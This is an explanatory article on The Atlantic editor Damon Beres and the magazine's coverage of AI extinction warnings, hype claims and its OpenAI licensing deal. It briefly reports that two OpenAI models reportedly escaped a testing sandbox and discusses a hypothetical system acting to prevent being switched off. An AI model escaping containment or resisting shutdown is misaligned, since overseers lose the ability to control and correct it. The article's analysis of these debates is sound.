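# Damon Beres and The Atlantic on AI risk, doom and hype

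## Damon Beres, his newsletter and the AI warnings of 2023

Damon Beres is an American journalist who has been a senior editor for technology at *The Atlantic* since August 2022. The US magazine, founded in 1857, covers politics, culture and ideas. Beres joined about three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that made artificial intelligence a subject for general readers. In the spring of 2023, prominent researchers and executives, including heads of companies building the technology, warned that AI could wipe out humanity. The Atlantic's writers have sometimes reported this as a danger and sometimes as a kind of boast.

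Beres worked in consumer technology journalism before he joined The Atlantic. According to *The Atlantic hires Beres as senior editor for tech coverage* (Roush, 2022), he was most recently editor-in-chief of Unfinished Media, a new outlet on technology and society, and before that he co-founded and ran OneZero, a technology publication on the blogging platform Medium. He had also been executive editor at Mashable and senior tech editor at The Huffington Post. He has a degree in journalism and sociology from New York University. He is now writing *Easy Mode*, a book for Scribner about technology and friction (the designers' word for the effort a task takes).

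According to a profile online in May 2026, Beres was on leave until July. The start date is less clear, so an AI article from the first half of 2026 can't count as his work unless other evidence links him to it.

Even outside the leave, crediting Beres takes some care. A magazine editor commissions articles or accepts writers' pitches, argues with the writer about structure and evidence, cuts the draft, and usually has a say in the headline and the line beneath it. Readers see almost none of this work, because bylines name writers. Most of The Atlantic's big AI features carry other people's names, chiefly those of the staff writers Matteo Wong and Charlie Warzel. If Beres edited one of them, a reader can infer that he thought the argument worth printing, but not that he agreed with it. The magazine has published articles on AI risk that flatly contradict each other, and an editor could publish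 all of them in good conscience without believing them all.

The most reliable evidence of Beres's views is what he signed himself, and much of that is in *Atlantic Intelligence*, the magazine's email newsletter about AI. It began in late 2023 as an eight-week series and was still running in 2025. Beres was its regular author, though Wong and other colleagues wrote editions too. A typical edition introduces a recent Atlantic article in a few paragraphs, then gives an excerpt and links to further reading, often with a postscript. This format makes it easy to mistake a colleague's argument for his. When Beres summarises an article to recommend it, his own views are in the sentences around the summary, and there are not always many of them.

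### The two warnings

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the earlier warning in March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. This open letter (the "pause letter") called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. (Training adjusts a model to fit enormous amounts of data.) The laboratories were to spend the time writing shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. Governments were to impose a pause if the companies did not stop quickly. Signatories included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the businessman Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Their worries included propaganda, lost jobs and humans losing control of civilisation.

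The other warning, the extinction statement, is a single sentence of 22 words that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released on 30 May 2023. It reads: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The signatories included Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI; Demis Hassabis, his counterpart at Google DeepMind; Dario Amodei of Anthropic; and the researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio. The center kept the statement short deliberately. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, told The New York Times that a long menu of proposed interventions would dilute the message. Columbia Journalism Review reported that the signatories did not necessarily agree on what the threat would look like or how to stop it.

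The pause letter asked companies to do something specific and expensive. Outsiders could check whether the companies complied, and they did not. The extinction statement asked everyone to treat a problem as a high priority but did not specify who should do what. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the statement but had not signed the letter. Critics emphasized this kind of contrast, including Wong in a reply that The Atlantic published within days.

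The risk the statement describes is usually called existential risk. The term covers human extinction caused by AI and any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a future in which people survive but never regain control of their affairs. Many people who worry about it are thinking of superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would far exceed the best human experts in almost every field. "Doomer" is the informal word for someone who thinks AI may well destroy humanity. It is often a taunt, and many people given the label reject it.

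Critics contrast existential risk with present harms, meaning damage that AI already does. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, named several in a tweet that Columbia Journalism Review quoted: data theft, heavy energy use, the spread of biases and the pollution of the information ecosystem. She accused "AI bros" of shouting about a monster to distract people from these harms. Hype means claims about what AI can do, or soon will do, that go beyond the evidence. People mostly use the word for promises, but Bender's side also applied it to the warnings.

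People can worry about both AI's existing problems and its future threats. John Mecklin, the editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, told the Review that the warnings would be useful if they moved governments to take AI's downsides seriously and start managing the technology. His magazine had just reported the suspicion that talk of future threats was a way to head off regulation of existing problems, and he saw no contradiction in running a variety of views. The Review advised journalists that they might have to get used to covering AI as an existential question, since experts were at least debating whether it was one.

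### The magazine's deal with OpenAI

On 29 May 2024, a day short of a year after the extinction statement, The Atlantic announced a business partnership with OpenAI, one of the companies its writers cover. OpenAI's *A content and product partnership with The Atlantic* (2024) sets out the public terms. Atlantic articles would appear in ChatGPT and other OpenAI products, with attribution and a link, and the magazine's product team would get privileged access to OpenAI's technology. The magazine was also building Atlantic Labs, an experimental website for AI tools. In its own announcement, The Atlantic (2024) added that the editorial team had no part in Atlantic Labs and that the magazine did not use AI to create its journalism.

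The announcement did not mention training. Nicholas Thompson, The Atlantic's chief executive and a former editor-in-chief of *Wired*, described the training terms in July in The Verge's *Why The Atlantic signed a deal with OpenAI*, an interview with Nilay Patel. OpenAI could train its models on Atlantic articles for two years. In return, it gave the magazine credits for using its software and paid a sum that Thompson would not disclose but called material to the magazine's revenue in 2024 and 2025. Patel objected that OpenAI would keep the benefit of the archive after the payments stopped. Thompson answered that OpenAI could use the articles only in models it built during the two years and would need a new agreement for later ones. It is unclear whether the two companies have made one.

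His case for signing was mostly defensive. He told The Verge that AI was coming and was more likely to turn out well for journalism if The Atlantic took part. He compared AI to a hurricane, saying you can be angry at the weather or put on a raincoat. He wanted money, readers and some say in how AI search products would display and link to news. He had also considered suing, as The New York Times had done, but chose the deal after weighing OpenAI's offer against what a lawsuit would cost and might bring in. Patel, a former copyright lawyer, called the legal question "a pure coin flip". Axios' *The Atlantic, Vox Media ink licensing, product deals with OpenAI* (2024) noted that such deals could bring publishers as much cash as a settlement, and much faster.

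Thompson even argued that by selling he was helping the Times. That sounds too convenient, but there is a legal point behind it, which the programmer Willison (2024) noted on his blog. Such deals put a market price on training text. One factor in whether copying counts as fair use is its effect on the market for the original work, and damage is easier to show when a market visibly exists.

Many of the staff were unpersuaded. The next day, the Atlantic Union (2024) issued a statement on behalf of members in editorial, business and technology jobs. It said that most of them had learned of the agreement from outside sources and that neither company would answer questions about its terms. The union objected that OpenAI had already trained on news articles without permission, and it wanted to see the terms and question management at an all-hands meeting. It also quoted an essay the magazine had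 published a week earlier, in which Jessica Lessin of the technology publication *The Information* warned that partnerships between tech companies and news outlets never work as planned. The union complained about secrecy and the use of its members' work, but did not allege that anyone had tried to influence a story. Later, Futurism's *At What Cost* relayed a report from the news site Semafor that the magazine's journalists were still expressing concern.

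Beres wrote the magazine's own article about the deal. *A Devil’s Bargain With OpenAI* (Beres, 2024) appeared on the day of the announcement and was rather hostile to The Atlantic's decision. Beres joked that publishers seemed to be dealing with the red guy with two horns, and he called OpenAI's behaviour erratic and ethically questionable. As a precedent he cited Facebook, which in 2016 was paying BuzzFeed to use its live video service; BuzzFeed staff wrapped rubber bands around a watermelon until it exploded. Facebook later lost interest in such arrangements, and by 2024 BuzzFeed was worth about 6 percent of its 2016 valuation. Thompson told Beres that the publishers' mistake had been to bet their businesses on Facebook. He answered "Nothing" when asked what the magazine would do differently in its journalism because of OpenAI.

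The rest of the article is a sample of how Beres thinks about AI when he writes under his own name. He worried about convincing fake media, AI-generated child-abuse material, and chatbots that attribute invented ideas to journalists. He noted that Google's new AI search answers had included advice to eat rocks. He also admitted that it is easy to "catastrophize", and that generative AI might turn out fine, even helpful, but he concluded that the path on offer "may well be a dead end". Every danger he listed is a present harm or a threat to journalism and the web, and he did not mention extinction. That omission is weak evidence of his views, since the article was about a media contract, but his thinking in it is closer to Bender's than to Hendrycks's.

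The harshest outside criticism came from a rival, Harper's Magazine. Its October 2024 cover showed The Atlantic's logo beneath those of Google, Amazon, Meta and Apple, and when readers asked why, the editors replied that The Atlantic was now "in effect, a subsidiary of Apple and a tool of OpenAI". The Apple claim rests on The Atlantic's ownership by the Emerson Collective, the company of Laurene Powell Jobs, widow of Apple's co-founder Steve Jobs. For the OpenAI claim, the editors cited the partnership and Barry C. Lynn's argument, in their cover story, that a publisher who takes a tech company's money will hesitate to report on that company as forcefully as it could. The editors conceded that Lynn was not writing about The Atlantic, and they named no article that the money had softened.

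Lynn's worry is still reasonable, and The Atlantic's main defence is the separation between its editors and its business side. Beres's article includes a disclosure that the editorial team does not report to Thompson and that corporate partnerships don't influence stories. Later Atlantic articles about OpenAI carry similar notices. Thompson told The Verge that he doesn't even talk to the editors, and that subscriptions bring in most of the magazine's revenue. If so, The Atlantic could lose OpenAI's money more easily than BuzzFeed could lose Facebook's. But these assurances come from interested people, and readers can't learn from a disclosure how anyone handled the conflict.

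Thompson's public role in AI also makes the separation between business and journalism harder to see from outside. He hosts a podcast, Atlantic Re:think's *The Most Interesting Thing in AI*, which appears in the sponsored section of the magazine's website rather than with its journalism. In October 2026, Tani (2026) reported in *CEO’s podcast sparks tensions atop The Atlantic* that the show had caused friction at the magazine. A few weeks earlier, Kafka had introduced Thompson as "a big AI guy" in *The Atlantic’s CEO on AI, Billionaire Owners, and Moonlighting as a Creator*. His enthusiasm has limits. He used AI to process his father's diaries for a memoir, but told the interviewer for Depth Perception's *Running on AI* that having it generate the sentences would be "unethical and wrong".

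None of these critics or reporters documents an effect of the partnership on The Atlantic's AI coverage. The articles that followed are evidence against the crude version of the fear, that the magazine would stop criticizing OpenAI. *OpenAI Is Just Facebook Now*, published in June 2024, about a week after the deal, reported that current and former employees were accusing leading AI companies of sacrificing safety for speed. A year later, in *OpenAI Can Stop Pretending*, Wong (2025) wrote that OpenAI was great at getting what it wanted, whatever its nonprofit mission. A subtler effect, such as stories that nobody proposed or a paragraph that came out a little milder, would be much harder to detect. Finding it would require comparing the magazine's treatment of OpenAI before and after May 2024, ideally against its treatment of companies that paid it nothing, and neither the union nor Harper's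 attempted that. The articles of 2023 predate the partnership, and Wong's reply to the extinction statement came out almost a year before the deal.

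## The argument that extinction warnings serve AI companies

Three days after the extinction statement, *Human Extinction Makes for Brilliant PR* (Wong, 2023) treated it as an advertisement. The essay, dated 2 June 2023, also circulated as *AI Doomerism Is a Decoy*. Wong, its sole author, makes the self-interest argument that AI companies gain from warning about their own products, so their warnings deserve suspicion. Most of the support comes from interviews with five critics of the industry, though the essay also includes the views of Yoshua Bengio and Dan Hendrycks.

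### What the companies are supposed to gain

Warning of extinction "makes the product seem more powerful," Emily Bender told Wong, "so powerful it might eliminate humanity." Wong added that the warnings cast chief executives as demigods with a technology on a par with fire or nuclear fission, and that an investor would feel foolish staying out. This is an inference about how investors think, and the essay cites no investor. The chronology is also awkward for the argument. Wong wrote that the companies showed an interest in safety only after ChatGPT's launch and "a cascade of funding", which means much of the money came before the warnings.

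The charge also depends on the technology being much weaker than the warnings imply. Otherwise the companies would simply be disclosing a real danger. Wong relied for this on Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, who called the threat "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". Whittaker said that newer models had more data and more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) but did not work in a fundamentally different way. Wong concluded that nothing on offer from Microsoft or Google gave any reason to expect the end of civilisation. That was a fair assessment of the products of June 2023, but the signatories were worried about later ones. Wong reported only one thing about those, which was that many of the experts interviewed doubted how far AI would progress.

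Their doubt is harder to justify now. Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development. They did so after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off testing environment.

Wong's argument about regulation is stronger. Two weeks before signing the statement, Sam Altman told a Senate panel that government intervention would be critical and proposed a new AI agency. Days later he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in the European Union if its AI rules were too strict. After a backlash, he tweeted that OpenAI had no plans to leave. Wong compared Altman to Mark Zuckerberg, who told Congress in 2018 that he would welcome "the right regulation" of Facebook, and Sam Bankman-Fried,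 who asked Congress for clear cryptocurrency rules in early 2022 and was under arrest for fraud by the end of the year. Whittaker predicted that the companies would hollow out any new agency. Deborah Raji, who studies algorithmic bias, said that setting one up would take decades, during which AI could do a lot of damage.

All this shows that Altman liked regulation in general more than he liked specific rules. He may still have believed the warning, since a person could fear superintelligence and also think Europe's rules for existing chatbots were costly and irrelevant to that danger. But his attitude to regulation is a good reason not to let OpenAI draft the rules. Wong's interviewees wanted rules the companies had not proposed: public documentation of training data, liability for libel and bad medical advice, antitrust law, and enforcement of existing civil-rights law.

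The last alleged gain is distraction. Raji told Wong that the "sci-fi narrative" draws attention away from problems people could start fixing today. The essay lists many of these, including biased medical diagnoses, sexist recruiting software, financial scams and nonconsensual pornography. Raji also suggested that the powerful might prefer to discuss extinction because the collapse of civilisation would hurt the privileged too, whereas algorithms now mainly hurt marginalised people. But listing present harms doesn't show that the extinction statement made anyone neglect them.

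Wong acknowledged that some signatories, including Bengio, seemed to believe what they had signed, and that Altman had written about the danger before OpenAI existed. Bender replied that even on a charitable reading, it was unclear why people who thought the technology was so dangerous would keep building it.

### Does a motive matter?

Wong's essay doesn't distinguish the claim that the warnings benefit AI companies from the claim that the companies issue them for that reason, which needs separate evidence. Many readers will also conclude that the danger is imaginary, but that needs its own evidence too, because companies can profit from saying things that are true. Pharmaceutical companies, for example, profit from saying that their drugs work, and some of the drugs do work.

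Motive still matters, because it affects how much a listener should learn from a warning. The usual measure is the probability that the speaker would give the warning if the danger were real, divided by the probability that they would give it if it weren't. Suppose a company would warn with 90 percent probability if its technology were dangerous and with 80 percent probability if it weren't, because the warning is flattering. The ratio is 1.125, and a listener who initially put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent should move to about 11. Now suppose the warning would hurt the company, and the probabilities are 30 percent and 3 percent. The ratio is 10, and the same listener should move from 10 percent to about 53. A selfish motive can make a warning nearly worthless as evidence, but it gives the listener no reason to drop below the original 10 percent.

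Many of the people who signed the extinction statement had no AI company to promote. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely, and Lichtenberg reports that Hinton put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent. In their book *The AI Con*, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna grant that some signatories are sincere but suggest that others want funding for their own research centres. Russell P. Johnson quotes the passage in Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*. The suggestion may be right, but researchers who study present harms need funding too, so discrediting people for that reason would rule out most experts on both sides.

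AI companies can also have a financial interest in dismissing the danger. Two weeks after Wong's essay, Fortune's *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction* (2023) reported that Aidan Gomez, whose company sells AI to businesses, considered such talk a distraction, as Raji did.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) criticized Wong in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, an essay on the feud between people who study present harms and people who study existential risk. He cited Wong as an example of "conspiracy theories" in which people raise safety concerns expressly to distract from real problems. The label fits the headline and Whittaker's talk of hijacked attention, but it is unfair to Wong's essay as a whole, given its concessions about Bengio and Altman. Häggström is open about sympathizing mostly with the safety side.

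Häggström's better objections are about evidence. The distraction claim assumes a fixed pool of attention, so that more coverage of extinction means less coverage of biased algorithms. But alarm about one danger might make people care more about AI's dangers in general, and Häggström found two preliminary studies that support this possibility. Grunewald looked at several measures of attention and resources after the two open letters of spring 2023, and found that work on present harms appeared to have gained substantially over the rest of that year. In an experiment by Friedrich, people who had first read about safety concerns became more willing to support action on present harms. Grunewald's comparison can't separate the effect of the letters from that of everything else that happened in 2023. Häggström calls neither study conclusive, but together they provide more evidence than Wong offered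 for the claim that extinction warnings distract from present harms.

Häggström also pointed out that the argument over distraction depends on whether the danger is real. If Whittaker is right about the ghost story, people should spend their time on something else. But he complained that critics seldom explain where the case for existential risk goes wrong. That case is much older than ChatGPT, so the companies did not invent it for a product launch. He traces it through Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) to a 2008 paper by Stephen Omohundro on the goals that an advanced AI would tend to adopt. Häggström then weakened his position somewhat by speculating about his opponents' psychology, including their politics. He labelled this as speculation, but explaining why people hold a view doesn't refute it, whether the explanation comes from him or from Wong.

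Some critics reached conclusions close to Wong's without guessing at anyone's sincerity. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published on the day of the statement, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) accepted that AI might one day wipe out humanity but argued that other problems were more urgent. They wrote that most signatories seemed to think runaway AI was some way off and would need an unpredictable scientific advance, and that people would misuse AI long before it went rogue. They also argued that executives who wanted to profit from creating the danger should not expect the public to trust them to control it, and that the regulations these executives proposed would entrench their power. They added that if the executives thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres and hand everything over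 to governments.

### From motives to effects

By 2025 the argument extended to people who wanted to stop AI development altogether. That year The Atlantic published science writer Adam Becker's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everyone. *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*, by Becker's friend Karpf, gives the review's title as *The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying*, but the review also circulated as *What AI's Doomers and Utopians Have in Common*. Because it was a book review, it may not have passed through Beres's technology desk.

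Religion News Service quotes Becker as saying that people who predict destruction "serve the same interests" as people who expect superintelligence to solve every problem. Both groups encourage the belief that superintelligence is coming and will be enormously powerful. This version of the argument can hold even if nobody is lying, since "useful idiots" are sincere by definition. Joseph Bernstein had earlier made a similar argument about social media. As Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* recalls, he argued that alarm about disinformation swinging elections supported Facebook's own sales pitch to advertisers.

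Almost nothing could count against this argument. If an executive's warning helps the industry, and so does a demand to ban the industry's main project, it is hard to say what warning wouldn't. Becker's version needs evidence that the warnings had the effect he describes. The AI researcher Gary Marcus at least offers a mechanism. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he argues that the noise about doom drowned out calmer predictions and gave the companies more power than their products deserved, until the government came to believe the story and tried to seize the technology. He makes this argument as someone who wants more work on AI safety.

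Wong returned to Bender's question in January 2026, this time about Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees, including Dario Amodei, founded and which has a reputation for caution. Wong (2026), in *Anthropic Is at War With Itself*, now charges the company with inconsistency between its warnings and its conduct: in the words of the subheading, it "can't quite bring itself to slow down". Anthropic's usual defence is that others will build the technology anyway, less carefully. Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, mocks this by imagining that Ford publishes a slick report on how its pickup trucks might burst into flames, then says it can do nothing while "less cautious" carmakers exist. But a real fire risk would call for a recall, so the analogy doesn't justify dismissing the warning.

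Beres made a related point in about July 2026, when he commented on Bluesky about the mismatch between Anthropic's safety messaging and its cheerful promotion of the return of its AI model Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, on 9 June. According to a notice that Willison (2026) reproduced, the company suspended both on 12 June to comply with US export controls and restored them on 1 July, the day after the government lifted the controls. Android Authority's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale* (2026) credited the company with major efforts to limit abuse before the suspension.

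Beres had noticed a real mismatch. Anthropic describes its work as a possible threat to humanity and had just had two models under export controls, yet it greeted their return like any other product news. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* raised the cynics' harder question of why Anthropic would release Fable at all if Mythos is so dangerous. But a company with something to sell would be expected to announce its products cheerfully, whether or not its researchers were worried. The mismatch is better evidence of what Anthropic does when safety and sales conflict than of what its staff believe. Beres's passing remark on social media is also weak evidence of his settled opinion.

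### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Staff beliefs became a public question on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of a model's training. He wrote on X that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out everyone before the decade is over, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* reproduces the full passage, in which he also said that executives sound more sensible in the press than in private. This is nearly the opposite of Wong's account, in which executives exaggerate in public.

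Coxon also gave up Anthropic equity to speak out. He told Axios' *Scoop* that he had worked at the company for four months and that employees must stay six before their equity vests. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He did keep equity in OpenAI, so a warning that raised the value of the whole industry could still make him richer. But he had accused both companies of acting irresponsibly, which makes it less likely that he was trying to promote their shares. He also said he feared that the pressure to race would lead Anthropic to compromise safety but that he had not seen it do so to keep up with competitors, which he probably would not have admitted if he were inventing a scandal.

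Colleagues who stayed at Anthropic backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence with the goals people intend. Samuel Marks, who leads other safety research there, said more senior employees were generally more concerned. Their testimony is weaker than Coxon's because they still work for the company. The blogger paddo (2026) relates in *I Agree With Jacob* that Amodei then said he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed, and released a plan under which Anthropic would keep building AI.

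Coxon could observe what his colleagues said in private, so his account is good evidence about whether they are sincere, but it is much less decisive about whether the danger is real. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, answered that Anthropic and OpenAI are not able to create superintelligence, and someone can give up a fortune for a mistaken belief. Coxon's audience of more than 100 million views within days isn't evidence either way. Lichtenberg notes that Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and that a belief can spread because people encounter it repeatedly, whether or not it is true.

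Critics still argued that the warnings were a sales pitch. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour called the episode "criti-hype", a term coined by Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Seymour did not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger meant what they said, and he noted that fears like theirs were part of the reason OpenAI was founded in 2015. In his view, the risk serves as a justification for building AI, on the grounds that conscientious people must build it before evil ones do.

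Seymour also attacked the case for existential risk directly, as Häggström had asked critics to do. He argued that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat, so people who worry about its goals are mistaking a pattern in its behaviour for a cause. This argument has substance, but it isn't enough to dismiss the risk. If a powerful system reliably acted to prevent people from switching it off, it would endanger them whether or not that pattern counted as a goal.

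Three weeks later, in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Michael Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, argued that a warning can be both alarm and advertising, "intentional or not". He pointed out that investors had put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI since the pause letter, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering trillion-dollar stock-market flotations. An investor might well reason that a technology able to end civilisation can also handle routine office work such as email. But investors had plenty of other reasons to put money into AI, and Serazio doesn't separate their influence from that of the warnings. His own research on more than seventy AI commercials also fits poorly with his argument. The commercials he describes offer efficiency, empowerment and help with book clubs, fan letters and eulogies, and apparently don't use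 extinction as a selling point.

A warning that impresses investors can still be bad for business if it also alarms voters and senators, and ordinary customers have good reason to recoil from it. In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) compared the industry's message to an advertisement for a microwave oven that might kill its owner. By September, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) was describing the labs as in "full panic" over public dislike of AI and data centres. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data-centre projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026, according to figures that Lichtenberg cites. Electricity bills probably explain more of that opposition than Bostrom's arguments about AI risk do. After Coxon's post, though, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders was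 already working on a bill to pause AI development.

The claim that the warnings are a decoy fails as a general explanation. Too many people have given them against their own interests, and by August 2026 Wong was also writing about catastrophe as a real danger. The claim that the warnings increase investment is plausible but unproven. The argument about power holds up. A company that stands to profit from a dangerous technology should not be the main judge of how dangerous it is, or write the rules for it, however sincere its staff. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence strengthens this argument, since it gives outsiders even less reason to leave the matter to the company. Lazar and colleagues made essentially this case on 30 May 2023, three days before Wong's essay appeared.

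## Doubts about what AI can do, in the newsletter and the features

Wong's June 2023 essay depended on AI being much weaker than the warnings implied. Beres was less sure. In *AI’s ‘Fog of War’* (2023), a December edition of Atlantic Intelligence, he noted that the total catastrophe some experts had warned of had not happened. Perhaps it was still coming, he wrote, or perhaps fears of existential risk had become "their own kind of AI hype, understandable yet unlikely to materialize." He added that "my own opinions seem to shift by the day." These remarks address existential risk more directly than anything in his article on the OpenAI deal.

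The rest of the edition is an interview with Gary Marcus, who has founded AI companies and had warned of "a moment of immense peril" in The Atlantic that March. Beres asked how that article had aged and whether President Biden's new executive order on AI was any good. He also raised an apparent tension in Marcus's position. Marcus had just suggested that generative AI (the kind that produces text, images and other material) might be reaching a plateau, so Beres asked what change he realistically expected.

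Marcus answered that Google could have spent almost any amount on its new model, Gemini, and had still not built something far better than GPT-4. "Why didn't they crush it? It's probably because they can't." This was weak evidence for a plateau, because it came from one company's attempt to match a rival. Marcus doubted one method, but he expected AI as a whole to go much further. He called GPT-4 a dress rehearsal for systems that would reason and understand the world, and predicted that in fifteen years the technology of 2023 would look like an old flip phone.

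The flaws that made Marcus doubt language models also alarmed him. The models "hallucinate", or produce false statements that sound plausible. Marcus said they also weren't smart enough to detect misuse, so a propagandist could use them to manufacture misinformation. And because nobody could explain why a model gave a particular answer, it was hard to check for problems such as bias. He wanted a "preflight" check before companies released a model on a large scale, similar to the US Food and Drug Administration's approval of drugs, followed by audits. Beres asked how anyone could write a law for a technology whose future form was unknown. Marcus proposed national and global agencies, because they could change the rules faster than a legislature could.

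The policy advice has held up better than the suggestion of a plateau. In May 2026, The Atlantic's *AI Has Broken Containment* reported that the Trump administration was considering testing or even licensing the most powerful models before release. Around the middle of that year, Marcus recalled in his newsletter, *Marcus on AI*, that preflight checks had been first on the list he gave a Senate hearing in 2023.

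Beres also asked Marcus whether generative AI was really more dangerous than older AI, such as facial recognition and social media recommendation algorithms. Marcus thought it made many existing problems worse and created some new long-term ones. Beres returned to the older systems in an edition about TikTok, written no later than March 2025. TikTok's combination of an endless feed and algorithms that learn a user's tastes had worked so well that Instagram, YouTube and even LinkedIn copied it. Beres wrote that generative AI was "still a largely speculative endeavor", while the most influential AI was the less flashy kind already running on people's phones.

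"Speculative" was a fair judgement about business. Beres was also right that a recommendation algorithm can shape a culture without anyone thinking of it as AI. But recommendation algorithms and generative AI are no longer so separate, because platforms such as TikTok now show users posts that generative AI makes easy to produce in bulk. In *Agentic AI Accounts*, the research group AI Forensics identified 354 automated TikTok accounts that posted material made almost entirely by generative AI, including fake medical advice. They had published more than 43,000 posts and collected over 4.5 billion views.

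Beres's colleagues also expressed doubts in the newsletter. In *Why AI is real hazard*, an excerpt from the 20 June edition, Wong (2025) divided people's experiences of generative AI into three kinds: it does something brilliant, saves them some effort, or fails completely. While he was writing, a Google AI answer gave the year as 2024. He complained that Silicon Valley was using the first two kinds of experience to justify pushing the tools on billions of people, who then also experienced the failures.

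### Warzel's "good enough" scenario

Charlie Warzel made the broadest case for doubt two months later. *AI Is a Mass-Delusion Event* (Warzel, 2025) opens with the former CNN anchor Jim Acosta interviewing a chatbot version of Joaquin Oliver, a teenager who died in the school shooting in Parkland, Florida. Oliver's parents had helped create it to campaign for gun control. Acosta asked it simple questions, and it replied in the language of a press release. Warzel was disgusted by the interview but couldn't bring himself to judge the parents. Oliver's mother talked to the chatbot for hours and loved to hear it say "I love you, Mommy" in her son's voice.

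Warzel thought this mixture of shock, confusion and ambivalence was typical of the period. Three years after ChatGPT's release, he wrote, one of AI's lasting effects was "to make people feel like they're losing it". He partly blamed the technology, since some people had suffered delusional breakdowns after forming relationships with chatbots, but he also blamed the way its makers talk. Sam Altman had told a comedian's podcast that data centres might eventually cover much of the world, or that people might build them around the solar system. Warzel wondered what someone driving to the grocery store was supposed to do with that information.

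He then asked what would happen if generative AI turned out to be "good enough", useful to many people but not revolutionary. Schools might still decay as students let chatbots do their thinking, and the industry might still pollute the internet and distort the economy, without the promised cancer cures to make up for it. Warzel called this possibly "the real doomer scenario". He saw little compelling evidence that the models would develop much further without a research breakthrough. OpenAI had just released GPT-5 to mixed reviews, and the model's mistakes in simple arithmetic made superintelligence look like "just a concept".

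Many others drew similar conclusions. That week the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 listed Warzel's headline among several as evidence that *“AI” skepticism went mainstream this week* (2025). According to Slashdot's *'AI Is Not Intelligent'*, another Atlantic essay that year went further and called the foundation of the AI industry "a scam" because companies were selling their products as thinking machines.

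### The bubble report

On 30 October 2025, Wong and Warzel examined AI's finances in *Here's How the AI Crash Happens*. The article opens in New Carlisle, Indiana, where Amazon had built seven data centres for Anthropic's use and planned 23 more. The 30 centres together would need more power than two cities the size of Atlanta. Worldwide spending on AI was on course to reach $375 billion in 2025 and $500 billion in 2026. AI-related stocks had produced three-quarters of the gains in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, since ChatGPT's launch. The chipmaker Nvidia had just become the first company worth $5 trillion.

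The Atlantic reported that AI spending accounted for 92 percent of US economic growth in the first half of 2025, which means the rest of the economy grew very little. AI's share of the economy itself was far smaller. If an economy grows from 100 to 101 and AI spending rises by 0.92, AI accounts for 92 percent of the growth even if nearly all economic activity is elsewhere.

Revenue was much less impressive. OpenAI probably took in $4 billion in 2024 and lost $5 billion, and a McKinsey report found that nearly 80 percent of companies using AI saw no significant effect on their profits. Wong and Warzel also wrote that each new model was a smaller improvement than the last, which made it less likely that the companies could reach superintelligence by spending more.

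The Atlantic's writers described how a crash might spread. If AI companies disappointed investors, tech stocks would fall, and hedge funds that had bought them with borrowed money would have to sell quickly. Those sales would push prices down further and hurt pension funds, insurers and ordinary savers. Investors would then sell other stocks too. If the losses reached the private-equity firms that had invested in data centres, a second crash could follow. In December, *Something Ominous Is Happening in the AI Economy* (Karma, 2025) compared the industry's tangled financing with the arrangements that preceded the 2008 financial crisis.

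Wong and Warzel thought success would be painful too, because a technology good enough to repay the investment would probably eliminate countless jobs before people could adapt. The fear is reasonable, but it leaves out the possibility that AI will be profitable and disruptive at a speed that societies can manage.

### Two AI universes

In February 2026 the magazine's account of AI's abilities changed, though not all at once. Wong (2026), in *Do You Feel the AGI Yet?*, was still sceptical of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the industry's favourite goal, which usually means a system that matches human thinking across most tasks. Less than two years earlier, the heads of the leading laboratories had roughly agreed that AGI would arrive in the late 2020s. Now, Wong reported, Dario Amodei thought it might arrive by the end of the year, Demis Hassabis thought it might take another decade,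 and Altman said it "kind of went whooshing by" already. Wong concluded that the idea was "squishy". That is a good objection to the term, but AI systems can become much more capable even if executives disagree about what counts as AGI.

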